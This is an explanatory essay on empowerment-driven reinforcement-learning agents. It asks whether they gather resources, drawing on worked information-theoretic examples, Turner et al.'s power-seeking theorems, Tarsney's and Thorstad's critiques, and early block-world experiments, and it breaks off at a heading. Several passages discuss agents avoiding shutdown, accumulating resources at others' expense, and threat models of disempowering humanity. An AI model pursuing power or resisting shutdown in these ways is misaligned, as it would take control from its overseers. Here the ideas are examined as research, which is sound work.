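# Whether Empowerment-Driven Agents Acquire Resources in Rich Open-Ended Environments

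## What is empowerment, and what would count as acquiring resources?

Empowerment is an information-theoretic measure of how much control an agent has over its future. It measures, in bits, how much the agent's possible actions can determine what it later observes. Researchers in artificial life and reinforcement learning (training programs by reward) use empowerment to motivate agents that have no task, and they predict that these agents will gather resources, take up tools and keep themselves alive. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) explains this by saying that a person with many resources can do more things than a poor one. For two decades, the supporting experiments used small grids, block worlds and pendulums. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) then reported resource gathering in Crafter, a much larger survival game, in *Scaling Empowered Agents*.

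The idea of empowerment comes from Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), they sought one utility function to replace the many that designers write by hand for each system and task. They noticed that animals strive for dominance, that people and states strive for money and power, and that good players of the board game Othello try to keep many moves available. As a rule of thumb, they suggested that anyone who does not know what to do should seek "higher status, more power, money and control". Resources were therefore part of the motivation from the start, but the paper did not show that agents acquire them, since its experiments involved only one box and one maze. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, later gave the everyday example that most people would rather own a corkscrew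 than not, even with no bottle to open.

### The agent and its reward

In this literature, an agent is anything that repeatedly chooses an action from a fixed set and receives an observation after the world changes. Its policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the total reward, which the designer usually ties to a task, for example by giving one point for finding a diamond. The agent, or the program that trains it, computes an intrinsic reward from the agent's own interaction with the world, without reference to such a task.

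Curiosity, the best-known example, rewards an agent for surprise or for learning, so the reward depends on what the agent has already experienced. Empowerment depends only on the present state and on what could follow from it. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, describe this as asking what would be a good state to be in, instead of what would be a good thing to do. An agent can be in a highly empowered state even if it has learned nothing new for a long time.

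### Counting influence in bits

The mathematics comes from the theory of communication. Treat the agent's action A as a message and the later state S′ as the signal that arrives. The mutual information between them is the average amount that the signal reveals about the message:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

Here H is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable before anyone observes it. The term H(S′) is large when the agent's actions lead to many different outcomes. The term H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known, and it is large when actions have unpredictable results. High mutual information therefore requires outcomes that are varied and under the agent's control.

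Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action. To remove that dependence, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv took the largest value that any distribution over actions could achieve, which communication theorists call the capacity of the channel. For a sequence of n actions starting in state s, the n-step empowerment is

Eₙ(s) = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | s)

where Sₙ is the state after the last action. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same result has an empowerment of zero. An agent that can reliably force the world into either of two states has one bit.

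In a deterministic world, the formula reduces to counting reachable outcomes. Each action sequence has exactly one result, so H(Sₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ) is zero and only the entropy of the outcomes remains. That entropy is greatest when all outcomes are equally likely, and the agent can always choose its actions to make them equally likely. With N reachable outcomes, the maximum is log₂ N.

Take an agent on a square grid that can move north, south, east or west. In the open, the four moves lead to four different cells, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, which both leave the agent where it is. The three possible outcomes are the two neighbouring cells and the corner itself, so the agent's empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. This is the maximum, reached when each outcome is equally likely. Choosing the four moves equally often would give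 only 1.5 bits, because two of them have the same result. Now suppose the open cell is sheet ice, and every attempted move sends the agent in a random direction. The agent can still reach the same four cells, but its empowerment is zero because its choice of move doesn't affect where it ends up.

Klyubin and colleagues proposed treating all of a dead agent's actions as having the same result, which makes its empowerment zero. An agent that seeks empowerment therefore has a reason to avoid dying, even without a separate reward for survival.

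### Control held and control used

An agent that always walks north across the open grid transmits no information through its actions, because its moves are predictable. Its empowerment is still 2 bits, because it could have gone elsewhere. Salge and colleagues stress that the action distribution that achieves the maximum differs from the one an empowerment-seeking agent follows. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), which applies the measure to people whom a robot assists, likewise uses the maximising behaviour to score a state, not to predict what anyone will do there.

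Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, separate two quantities that earlier work had sometimes run together. Their definitions rest on skills. A skill is one of a family of policies, and an input vector z selects which one the agent runs. Effective empowerment is the mutual information between z and the future state that a particular family of skills achieves from a particular starting point. Potential empowerment is the most that any family could achieve from there:

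E_pot(s) = max over π of E_eff(π, s)

Their example is a hiker on a mountain. Effective empowerment measures how much control an agent exerts with a set of skills, as the hiker does by walking down one of many trails. Potential empowerment measures how much control the agent could exert from a given place, such as the peak if the hiker climbs there and stays.

An agent that seeks potential empowerment is rewarded for reaching states from which it could do many things, whether or not it does any of them. It benefits from carrying wood, but the reward gives it no reason to build with that wood unless building opens further options, and using up the wood may even lower its reward. This distinction affects how to interpret experiments. In their Crafter work, Ji and colleagues train one policy to seek empowered states and a set of skills that start from those states. If a skill builds a house,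 the agent is using control it has already gained, so evidence of what the agent seeks should come from the behavior of the seeking policy.

### Which outcomes, and how far ahead

Computing empowerment requires first deciding which outcomes count as different. *Empowerment*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, also from 2005, gives the example of turning a page in a book. Turning it with the left hand and turning it with the right are the same action if only the visible page matters, but different actions if the feel of the hands matters too. The outcome variables are the features used in the calculation, and they can be a small part of what the agent observes.

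The 2005 box experiment shows how much empowerment depends on the choice of outcome variables. An agent on an endless grid can move in four directions or stand still. In five steps it can reach 61 cells, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. The experimenters then added a box that the agent could push. When the outcome variables included the box's position, empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, or about 221 distinct combinations of agent and box positions. When they left it out, empowerment stayed at 5.93 bits in every cell. The agent had the same physical abilities in both cases, but it had a reason to approach the box only when the box's position counted as an outcome.

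A designer can therefore steer an agent towards certain objects without rewarding it for a task. Sometimes this is necessary because, as Ji and colleagues note, an agent can otherwise obtain high empowerment by disturbing variables that are controllable but meaningless. For Crafter, they counted outcomes over the agent's inventory and left out health, hunger and thirst, because full control over those would include skills that deliberately lower them. The choice is sensible, but it ties the reward to possessions. If an agent collects possessions under that reward, this is weaker evidence of a general tendency to acquire resources than if it collects them while its reward concerns something else.

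The other setting is the horizon, the number of steps ahead at which outcomes count. With a one-step horizon, an agent in a locked cupboard may have the same empowerment as one in an open field, provided no wall is directly beside the agent. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv point out in *Keep Your Options Open* (2008) that only features the agent can reach within the horizon affect empowerment, and that empowerment jumps once a movable object comes within reach. For example, a pickaxe that takes thirty steps to make and use adds nothing to empowerment at a horizon of ten.

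In a small world, lengthening an agent's horizon helps only up to a point. In the 10 × 10 maze of the 2005 experiments, one-step empowerment ranged from 1 bit in the dead ends to 2.32 bits in the most open cells, and five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits. Salge and colleagues observe that with a hundred steps the agent could reach every cell from every other, so its empowerment would be log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits, everywhere. The agent would then have no reason to prefer one cell to another, a problem they call the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods".

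Recent work often replaces the fixed number of steps with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The outcome is then the state at a random future time, on average about 1/(1 − γ) steps away, or roughly a hundred steps for γ = 0.99. In this newer work, an agent following a skill can also react to what happens along the way, whereas most earlier calculations fixed the whole action sequence in advance.

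### What would count as acquisition

Papers on empowerment use similar words for quite different behaviours. An agent moving to the middle of a room, for example, is poor evidence that it would hoard resources. Here, acquisition means coming to hold or control something that increases what the agent can do later. Accumulation means continuing to acquire when more would be of no use within the horizon. The table orders the relevant behaviours by how much they imply about power.

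| Behaviour | Example | What the agent comes to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a central position | Walking away from the walls of an arena | Nothing; only its location changes |
| Altering the environment | Digging a passage or building steps | Nothing exclusive; other agents could use the passage too |
| Using a tool | Making a pickaxe and breaking stone with it | An object with an immediate use |
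| Gathering materials | Collecting wood before any need for it | A stock that widens later options |
| Accumulating beyond use | Collecting more wood when the stock already covers every use within the horizon | A surplus |
| Holding territory against others | Keeping rivals away from a forest | Control that others lose |

The claim that empowerment produces a drift toward power requires accumulation beyond use. A drift is a tendency for control to keep growing, and an agent could show any of the first four behaviours and then stop. Gathering is a necessary step, but a squirrel that stores enough nuts for one winter also gathers. If "power" means power over others, the claim also requires the last behaviour, and that behaviour must keep expanding. An agent that defends one patch indefinitely is territorial, but its control does not grow.

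Accumulation is the hardest of these to recognise, because an observer has to know what the agent could use. Suppose an agent has a horizon of fifty steps, can lay one stone per step and has no other use for stone. It can use at most fifty stones, so carrying thirty is not evidence of hoarding. If it keeps quarrying when it already has two hundred, either something other than options within the horizon is driving it or it has learned its reward badly.

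Whether these behaviours can appear depends on the environment. In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) associate open-ended environments with newly generated worlds, skills that the agent must learn and reuse, and long-term dependencies, and they judge simple grid suites such as Minigrid too easy. To study resource acquisition, a rich environment should be too large for the agent to reach everything within its horizon, and the agent should see only part of it at a time. It should have chains of recipes, in which one item is useful mainly for making the next, so that the agent has more reason to gather. It also needs hazards that harm an agent that does nothing, and rivals that compete for the same things. Episodes must last long enough for a surplus to build up, because a reset after a hundred steps would hide accumulation even in an agent inclined to it.

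Crafter meets most of these conditions. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduces it as a simplified, two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Each episode has a new 64 × 64 map, of which the player sees only nine cells by seven at a time. To collect a diamond, the player needs an iron pickaxe, which requires wood, coal, iron, a table and a furnace. Building the furnace requires stone, and mining stone requires a wooden pickaxe. The player must also eat, drink, sleep and fend off zombies and skeletons, and an episode ends at death or after 10,000 steps. Hafner observes that in many earlier environments an agent could survive by doing nothing, which let agents trained on intrinsic rewards settle on degenerate solutions.

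Crafter is still modest by current standards. Matthews and colleagues rewrote it as Craftax-Classic, which runs much faster. In that version, an ordinary agent trained on the game's own rewards reached about 90 per cent of the maximum reward in under an hour on a single graphics processor. Crafter also has no second player competing for the same wood, so it can test whether agents gather and accumulate resources, but not whether they hold territory against rivals.

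## Why would such an agent gather resources, and when would it stop?

Empowerment rises with the number of distinct outcomes an agent can bring about. Resources and tools make more outcomes possible, while death leaves only one, whatever the agent does. An agent that maximises its empowerment should therefore gather materials, equip itself and stay alive. This argument depends on several conditions, however, and the same calculation also gives the agent a reason to stop gathering.

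### From outcomes to acquisition

Suppose an agent can reach twenty cells within its horizon, which gives it 4.32 bits of empowerment. It then picks up a lamp with an on/off switch. Ignoring the time it takes to use the switch, the agent can now finish in any of the twenty cells with the lamp on or off, which makes forty outcomes, or 5.32 bits. Empowerment here is the logarithm of the number of outcomes, so an object that can be set either way in every cell doubles that number and adds one bit, however much the agent already controls.

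Tools can be worth more because they open up new places or recipes. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues give an example on a 5 × 5 grid with internal walls. The agent starts at one end of a hallway and needs a key from the other end to enter certain parts of the grid. They trained a policy whose only reward was potential empowerment, the control available from a state. The agent fetched the key and then walked back to the centre square, where it had more possible futures than it would have had without the key. The grid holds only one key, so the example cannot show whether the agent would collect more than it needs.

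*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) argues that because death reduces empowerment to zero, agents with higher empowerment should, on average, be better able to avoid death.

That inference works only if the agent adds up its empowerment over time. An agent standing next to a lava pit on an open grid has four moves, which lead to three safe cells and to death. These are four distinct results, so its one-step empowerment is 2 bits, the same as anywhere else in the open. If it looked only at its present empowerment, it would have little reason to keep away from the edge. Ji and colleagues define the seeking policy as one that maximises the discounted sum of potential empowerment over all future steps, which includes the empowerment the agent would lose after dying. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that would otherwise have 2 bits at every step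 loses almost 200 bits by stepping into the lava.

Salge and colleagues hoped that empowerment would unify drives as different as accumulating money, leading a gang, staying healthy and keeping a good blood sugar level. People often treat more money as better without limit, but blood sugar has a right level, and too much is harmful. Whether an empowerment-driven agent keeps gathering a resource or stops at some level depends on how much each extra unit adds to its empowerment.

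### What another unit is worth

An invented example shows how the value of a resource changes as the stock grows. An agent holds m identical blocks of stone. At each step it may spend one block or wait, and the outcome is the number it has spent after n steps. It can spend none, one, two and so on, up to its whole stock or the number of steps, whichever is smaller. There are therefore min(m, n) + 1 outcomes, and its empowerment is

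E = log₂(min(m, n) + 1)

The table gives the values for a horizon of 200 steps.

| Blocks held | Outcomes | Empowerment (bits) | Added by the last block (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.58 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.42 |
| 12 | 13 | 3.70 | 0.12 |
| 101 | 102 | 6.67 | 0.014 |
| 200 | 201 | 7.65 | 0.007 |
| 300 | 201 | 7.65 | 0 |

Each further bit requires roughly twice the stock. Beyond 200 blocks, another one adds nothing, because the agent could not spend it in time.

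A varied stock gives the agent much more empowerment than an equally large stock of one material. An agent with twelve blocks of stone can spend between zero and twelve of them, which gives 13 outcomes, or 3.7 bits. If it instead holds three units each of stone, wood, coal and seeds, it can spend between zero and three of each, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 outcomes, or 8 bits. Both figures assume the agent has at least twelve steps. With only six, the mixed stock still gives 7.2 bits and the stone 2.8. Given enough time, adding a thirteenth block of stone to the pile of twelve would add 0.11 bits, while adding one unit of a new material would add 1 bit.

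An agent with this objective should therefore collect a few of each resource before it collects many of any one. Its gathering should slow as its stock grows and stop at a level set by its horizon. In practice it should stop earlier, because gathering takes time. The 101st block adds 0.014 bits per step, or at most 1.4 bits over the agent's future at a discount factor of 0.99. If fetching the block means spending two steps in a corner where empowerment is one bit lower, the agent loses about two bits, which is more than it gains.

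### When the plateau moves

The example assumes that only the number of spent blocks matters. If their arrangement matters too, a given stock of blocks provides more empowerment. Suppose an agent walks ten steps down a corridor and can leave a block in each cell or leave the cell empty. One block gives it 11 possible patterns (3.46 bits), five give 638 (9.3 bits) and ten give 1,024 (10 bits). Empowerment still stops rising at ten blocks, but five provide 93 per cent of the maximum.

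The value of a stock also depends on how easily the agent could replace it. In a simple example, an agent in a forest can collect one log, burn one or wait at each step, and the outcome is the number of logs it holds. Over ten steps, an agent that starts with no logs can finish with anything from none to ten, which gives 3.46 bits of empowerment. An agent that starts with a large pile can finish with anything from ten fewer to ten more, which gives 4.39 bits, so the pile adds less than one bit. In a desert, where the agent could burn logs but not collect them, ten logs would add the full 3.46 bits. The agent therefore has the most reason to carry wood when it is about to leave the forest.

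If the agent uses a discount factor instead of a fixed horizon, the benefit of gathering blocks levels off gradually. With a factor of 0.99, the chance that the outcome lies more than 300 steps ahead is about 5 per cent, so a 301st block still has a small value.

Upkeep and losses can raise the plateau. An agent that must burn one log at every step to stay warm needs logs for all the steps over which it adds up its reward, which can be far more than it could use within one horizon. An agent that expects thieves or rot also has a reason to hold spares. An observer would have to allow for upkeep and expected losses before calling a large stock a surplus.

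The number of action sequences an agent can carry out also limits its empowerment, whatever it owns. An agent with five actions has 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible sequences in ten steps. It cannot bring about more outcomes than it has sequences, so its ten-step empowerment is at most 23.2 bits. In general, the limit over n steps is n log₂ |A|, where |A| is the number of available actions. To keep increasing its empowerment, an agent would have to keep gaining new actions, for example by acquiring extra arms that it can move at the same time, or keep extending its horizon. An agent in a game with a fixed set of buttons and a fixed horizon can do neither.

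### What the agent can tell apart

As the box experiment showed, the choice of outcome variables can create or remove a reason to approach an object. It also affects how much a stock of resources is worth to the agent.

Suppose the twelve units in the earlier example are pebbles, three in each of four colours, that the agent can only throw away. The pebbles give the agent 8 bits of empowerment if it can tell the colours apart and 3.7 bits if it is colour-blind. They give it none if its outcome variables cover only its own position. If the units were instead planks that can bridge a river, even an agent that counts only positions would have a reason to carry them, because they change where it can go.

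The agent may also pass up resources for other sources of control. Ten light switches have 2¹⁰ settings, so an agent with ten steps available has 10 bits of control over them. If the agent had to choose between the switches and the 8-bit mixed stock, it would stay by the switches.

### Empowered states are central, but not always useful

Salge and colleagues proposed that empowerment would produce behaviour useful for a wide range of goals, and called this the AI empowerment hypothesis. They noted one clear exception, which is that the agent will not seek out the state its designer wants it to reach if that state is not highly empowered. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues prove part of the hypothesis and show where it fails.

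They begin with all the futures that an agent could bring about from a state s. Each policy produces a probability distribution p over where the agent will be at a random later time, and P(s) is the set of all such distributions. To measure how far apart two distributions are, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p ‖ q), the average extra surprise of an observer who expected q when the truth was p. They prove that

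E_pot(s) = min over q of max over p in P(s) of D(p ‖ q)

An agent's potential empowerment equals the smallest worst-case error an observer can achieve with a single forecast, q, made without knowing what the agent plans to do. Geometrically, this is the radius of the smallest ball that contains every future the agent could choose. A highly empowered state is central in that the agent can reach very different futures from it.

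The same reward can draw an agent to different places, not necessarily the middle of the map, depending on how far ahead it looks. On an 8 × 8 grid divided into two rooms by a wall with a gap in the corner, empowerment was highest in the middle of each room with a discount factor of 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.95, which corresponds to a longer horizon, it was highest at the gap, from which the agent could quickly reach either room.

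In a finite world, potential empowerment also has a maximum, the logarithm of the number of states. If each cell of a 64 × 64 map can be empty or filled, there are 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ arrangements, and the maximum is 4,096 bits. An agent with few actions and a short horizon would reach the limit set by its number of possible action sequences long before that.

Ji and colleagues then ask whether an empowered agent is well prepared for a task that it learns about later. The agent has a set of skills, and the test assigns each state an independent random reward that favours no state in advance. The agent picks the skill with the highest expected reward. They prove that the average result, J, satisfies

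J ≥ I / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8

where I is the mutual information between the skill and the future state, measured in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). The right-hand side is about half of I. In a tabular world, one with a finite list of states, skills that give the agent more control therefore guarantee a higher minimum level of adaptation to unknown rewards.

A higher minimum can come with a lower average reward. In one of their examples, the agent can reach either of two end states with certainty, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment. In another, it can aim at any of three end states but hits its target only 23 times in 30, which gives it about 0.57 bits. Yet the average reward after adaptation, calculated from these probabilities, is about 0.80 in the first case and 0.95 in the second. An agent choosing by empowerment would take the first position, even though it prepares the agent less well.

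In continuous worlds, an agent can have a lot of control that is almost useless. Ji and colleagues construct a world with K skills, each leading to its own target inside a tiny ball of radius ε. The skills carry γ log K of information however small the ball is. If the reward changes smoothly with position, by at most one unit per unit of distance, the returns of any two skills differ by at most 2γε. K can grow without limit, so the empowerment of the starting state can too, while the agent gains almost nothing from being able to choose. For example, a robot that can place a pen at a million distinguishable points within a millimetre has 19.7 bits of empowerment at a discount factor of 0.99. That is more than twice the value of the mixed stock of twelve units, although hardly any task depends on which point the robot picks.

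The guarantee can also fail in finite worlds if rewards vary only in ways that the agent's skills do not affect. For example, an agent may learn many ways to arrange the furniture in a room without getting any better at keeping the room warm. It makes sense for an empowerment-driven agent to seek resources when its outcome variables match what later tasks require. Otherwise, it may have more reason to refine some trivial form of control.

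### Control as the goal and control as a means

An empowerment maximiser's final goal is control, whereas most arguments that artificial agents will seek power concern agents with other final goals. An agent whose goal is to make paperclips, for example, has a use for money and energy because they help it do so. Philosophers call such things convergent instrumental goals if they would help with a wide range of final goals.

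Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put the instrumental argument into mathematical form. They define the power of a state as the average return that an agent could earn from it across many possible reward functions R, if it always followed the best policy:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E_R[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the return of the best policy. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence, and the factor in front keeps the value finite as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, an agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the higher of two draws.

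By the same reasoning, a choice of N places to stay gives a power of N/(N + 1). If each outcome in the unit-counting example is a place to stay, the 13 outcomes from twelve blocks of stone give a power of 0.93, and the 256 outcomes from the mixed stock give 0.996, about 7 per cent more. Empowerment more than doubles, from 3.7 to 8 bits. With rewards distributed in this way, an agent that uses control as a means has much less reason to keep gathering than one that values control for itself.

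The main theorems of Turner and colleagues show that if one action leads to a copy of everything another offers, and to more besides, it tends to be optimal for most reward functions. "Most" here means that if you take any reward function and rearrange its rewards among the states in every possible way, the action with more options is favoured at least as often as the other. Similar reasoning shows that agents maximising their long-run average reward tend to avoid shutdown, since a shut-down agent can reach no other state. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, even though most of them look nothing like the game's score. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that agents that care about the distant future accumulate resources at the expense of others.

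Even when power is useful on average, an agent with a particular goal may do better by ignoring it. In one of their examples, one path leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. Going to the more powerful state is optimal with probability only 1/3, because it is a detour for most reward functions. An agent rewarded for power would still go there.

Turner and colleagues also criticise empowerment as a measure. It requires an arbitrary horizon, and in one small world its value depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even. Because it counts only the final state, it can give two positions equal scores even when one offers more control along the way. They suggest that counting whole trajectories might solve this.

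### Why power does not rank every option

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) makes fewer assumptions about what agents want. Its agents choose between branches of a decision tree, and each branch makes available a set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes). If one branch offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose it. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the branch with the larger set. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power might extend the set in this way, though he admits this involves considerable idealisation. Survival usually extends the set too, since a living agent could do nothing and get roughly the same lottery as a dead one.

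Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. His proof in effect compares a veto with a boost. With ten possible outcomes, the veto lets the agent rule out one and leaves the other nine equally likely. The boost makes one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the veto, because the boost would leave a 1 in 12 chance of that outcome. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the boost, which gives it a 25 per cent chance of that outcome, compared with 11 per cent under the veto.

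Empowerment does rank these options. With ten outcomes, the veto is worth 0.152 bits and the boost 0.133. With twenty, the boost is worth more, at 0.079 bits to the veto's 0.074. An empowerment maximiser therefore prefers the veto in the first case and the boost in the second, whereas knowing only that an agent wants power in general would not be enough to predict either choice. The preference depends only on how strongly the agent's choice affects the result, not on which outcomes are good.

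Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty, because nearly any goal gives an agent a reason to want such power. He also notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If a group of friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any suggestion, each of them has complete power over the toppings. Likewise, two agents can both have high empowerment if neither interferes with the other.

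### From useful to pursued

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that agents won't necessarily pursue power just because it is useful to them. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Arguments for an existential catastrophe also require agents to pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently, not just some power.

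Thorstad applies a similar objection to the way Turner and colleagues count reward functions. The number of rearrangements of a reward function that favour an action does not show how likely a trained agent is to have one of those rearranged functions. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street and abhors robbing her. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have become one.

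Some of these objections no longer apply when designers reward control directly. If empowerment is an agent's only reward and training succeeds, the agent pursues control and has no other values to limit that pursuit. Nobody needs to count possible reward functions, because the designer has chosen one. Tarsney's incompleteness result no longer prevents a prediction, although the prediction depends on the designer's choice of outcome variables and horizon. If empowerment is only one part of the reward, Thorstad's bank example applies again, since the other parts can outweigh empowerment.

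Thorstad's objection about degree still applies. Rewarding control gives an agent a reason to acquire things, but the unit-counting example shows that this reason can weaken quickly and then vanish. Thorstad also objects that Turner and colleagues' results about keeping options open do not establish that agents would accumulate resources in ways that harm others. Counting units helps connect options with resources, but it does not show that other agents must lose out. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people might even close off options, because it could leave fewer agents to interact with.

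Another of Thorstad's objections applies more strongly to empowerment maximisers. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move between freely but never leave. Under most reward functions, as Turner and colleagues count them, an agent would do best to go there. An agent with a task might see that these states are nearly equivalent for its purposes, but an empowerment maximiser would treat them as different outcomes as long as its outcome variables distinguished them. A Dreamland with 1,000 states would give it almost 10 bits of empowerment at every step, without the need to gather resources or risk death. Designers might use such a place to keep the agent harmless, but in an experiment on resource gathering, a similar source of easy control could stop the agent from gathering anything.

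These arguments assume that the agent knows how to use what it has. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would lead a person to pick the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say the person has the power to win. They therefore also define power relative to the policies an agent knows. Similarly, iron is worth little to an agent that hasn't learned to make anything from it. An agent that estimates empowerment from its own skills may therefore start gathering a material only after it has learned to use it.

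Training can also produce a habit of collecting that the reward does not justify. Thorstad describes an agent trained to open chests with keys. In environments with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. It had been rewarded for opening chests, so the surplus keys were a sign of faulty learning, but an observer who saw only its inventory could have mistaken them for evidence of a drive to accumulate.

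## What did empowerment agents do in small worlds with blocks and tools?

From 2005 onwards, researchers tested empowerment in worlds small enough for a computer to work out, or at least sample, everything an agent could bring about. The agents balanced poles, dug tunnels, bridged lava and walled themselves off from danger. Each world also limited what an agent could own, usually to nothing or a single object. These limits matter as much as the agents' behaviour in judging whether such agents gather resources.

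### Mazes, boxes and poles

The earliest results come from the box and maze experiments of 2005, in which Klyubin and colleagues mapped the empowerment of every cell in a grid but did not have an agent move through it. An agent following the map would have approached a box that it could see and push, and kept away from a fixed box, which blocks some paths. Next to a fixed box, five-step empowerment fell from 5.93 bits (61 reachable cells) to as little as 5.86 bits (58 cells). In the maze, ten-step empowerment tended to be highest in the cells with the shortest average distance to all the others. The agent could push the box but not carry or store it, and the maze contained nothing to take.

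In 2008, Klyubin and colleagues used empowerment to control a cart with a pole hinged to its top. The controller could push the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons. To calculate a state's empowerment, it considered all 1,024 sequences of ten pushes and counted how many different final pole angles they produced, with the angles sorted into 101 bins. At each step it chose the push that led to the state with the higher empowerment. This kept the pole upright, although nobody had given the controller that goal. Once the pole tips beyond a critical angle, it will fall whatever the cart does, so empowerment there is zero.

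Empowerment was up to 0.07 bits higher when the pole was leaning to one side and swinging back towards the vertical than when it was upright, but the controller could not get the pole into those states and keep it there. A map of empowerment can therefore be a poor guide to behaviour, since an agent may be unable to reach the states with the highest empowerment and stay in them.

Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, studied harder balancing problems. In one, a motor was too weak to lift a hanging pendulum in a single movement and had to swing it back and forth to build up energy. An agent looking three steps ahead swung the pendulum up and held it there, almost as directly as a controller optimised for that task. Another agent kept a simulated bicycle upright from a wide range of starting positions. A third brought a two-part robot, resembling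 a gymnast on a high bar, into a handstand, helped by a balancing action that the researchers had supplied and that worked only near the handstand. Jung and colleagues chose the horizon, the number of steps the agent looked ahead, informally for each problem, taking the shortest one that produced the desired effect. Their results therefore show that a suitable horizon exists for each problem, but not that the behaviour can be predicted in advance.

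Balancing is a form of survival, so these experiments support the prediction that empowered agents avoid states where their actions make no difference. But a pendulum has nothing to collect. The closest thing to acquisition in the same paper is a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid that can pick up a passenger and deliver them to one of four places. Its three-step empowerment ranged from about 2.2 to 4 bits. Empowerment rose near a waiting passenger, and near the destination once the passenger was in the car, because the taxi had an extra way to change its world in both places. The result was again a map of empowerment values, and the taxi could carry only one passenger.

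### A world made of blocks

In their 2014 experiments, Salge and colleagues placed an agent in a three-dimensional grid inspired by Minecraft, where each cell is empty or holds earth or the agent. The agent's twelve actions are to move north, south, east or west, to interact with any one of the six adjacent cells, to destroy the block it is carrying, and to do nothing. It can carry only one block at a time. If it isn't carrying a block, interacting with earth picks the earth up. If it is, interacting with an empty cell puts the block there. The standard agent can climb one block at a time and falls if nothing is beneath it. Earth does not fall, so blocks can hang in the air.

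This agent used an exact model of the world to choose its actions and did no learning. For each of the twelve actions, it simulated 1,000 random sequences of 15 further actions from the resulting state and counted the different places where it could end up. It then took the action with the highest count. It sampled sequences because there are 12¹⁵, or about 15 million billion, which is too many to check.

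The agent counted outcomes only by its own location, not by whether it held a block or how the earth was arranged. If it took a block, it did so because holding or removing the block gave it more places to go. This makes the experiment a cleaner test of acquisition than the later work in Crafter.

### Three bodies, three uses for earth

The first experiment used a world of 3 × 3 × 8 cells, with 45 blocks of earth filling the lowest five layers and 27 cells of open space above them. Salge and colleagues placed agents with three different bodies in copies of this world and let each act for 1,000 turns.

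The climbing agent usually dug down first and then used the earth to build structures like staircases, which took it to the upper layers. The hole it left generally served as a staircase too. In a typical run, the agent's estimated empowerment rose until about turn 700, and then it stayed more or less at the top of its stairs.

A comparison from the year before suggests that random digging alone does not explain this building. *Changing the Environment based on Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge and Polani, 2013) tested a similar agent in a 3 × 3 × 10 world, with 10,000 sampled sequences per state. The empowered agent built a stair-like structure within about 100 steps, whereas an agent acting at random barely changed the earth. In a world filled with earth, the empowered agent dug tunnels by taking and destroying blocks.

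The flying agent of 2014 could move up and down freely, so earth only got in its way. It picked up blocks and destroyed them, clearing the middle of its world and often leaving the corners standing. The third agent could neither fly nor climb, and it usually stayed where it was. If it had dug itself into a hole, it could not have got out. Its empowerment estimate still included the cells below, because it could have dug down to them. It kept those cells available by never going there, so it held control that it did not use.

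All three agents had the same reward and the same 45 blocks. The climber built with the blocks, the flyer got rid of them, and the third agent left them alone. Empowerment therefore doesn't make agents seek material in general. Whether a block is a resource depends on what the agent's body can do with it, and the flyer was best off with none. Anyone testing the prediction that empowerment-driven agents acquire resources first has to establish that the objects would give that particular agent more options.

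The value of improvements to the landscape also depended on the agent's body. Salge and colleagues calculated how much empowerment each body would have had in the worlds that the others had shaped. The climber and the flyer each had more empowerment in its own world than the other would have had there. But another agent of the same kind could use a finished staircase at once. Salge and Polani suggested that a group of such agents might rebuild a world to their common benefit, as insects build a hive.

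### What a single block was worth

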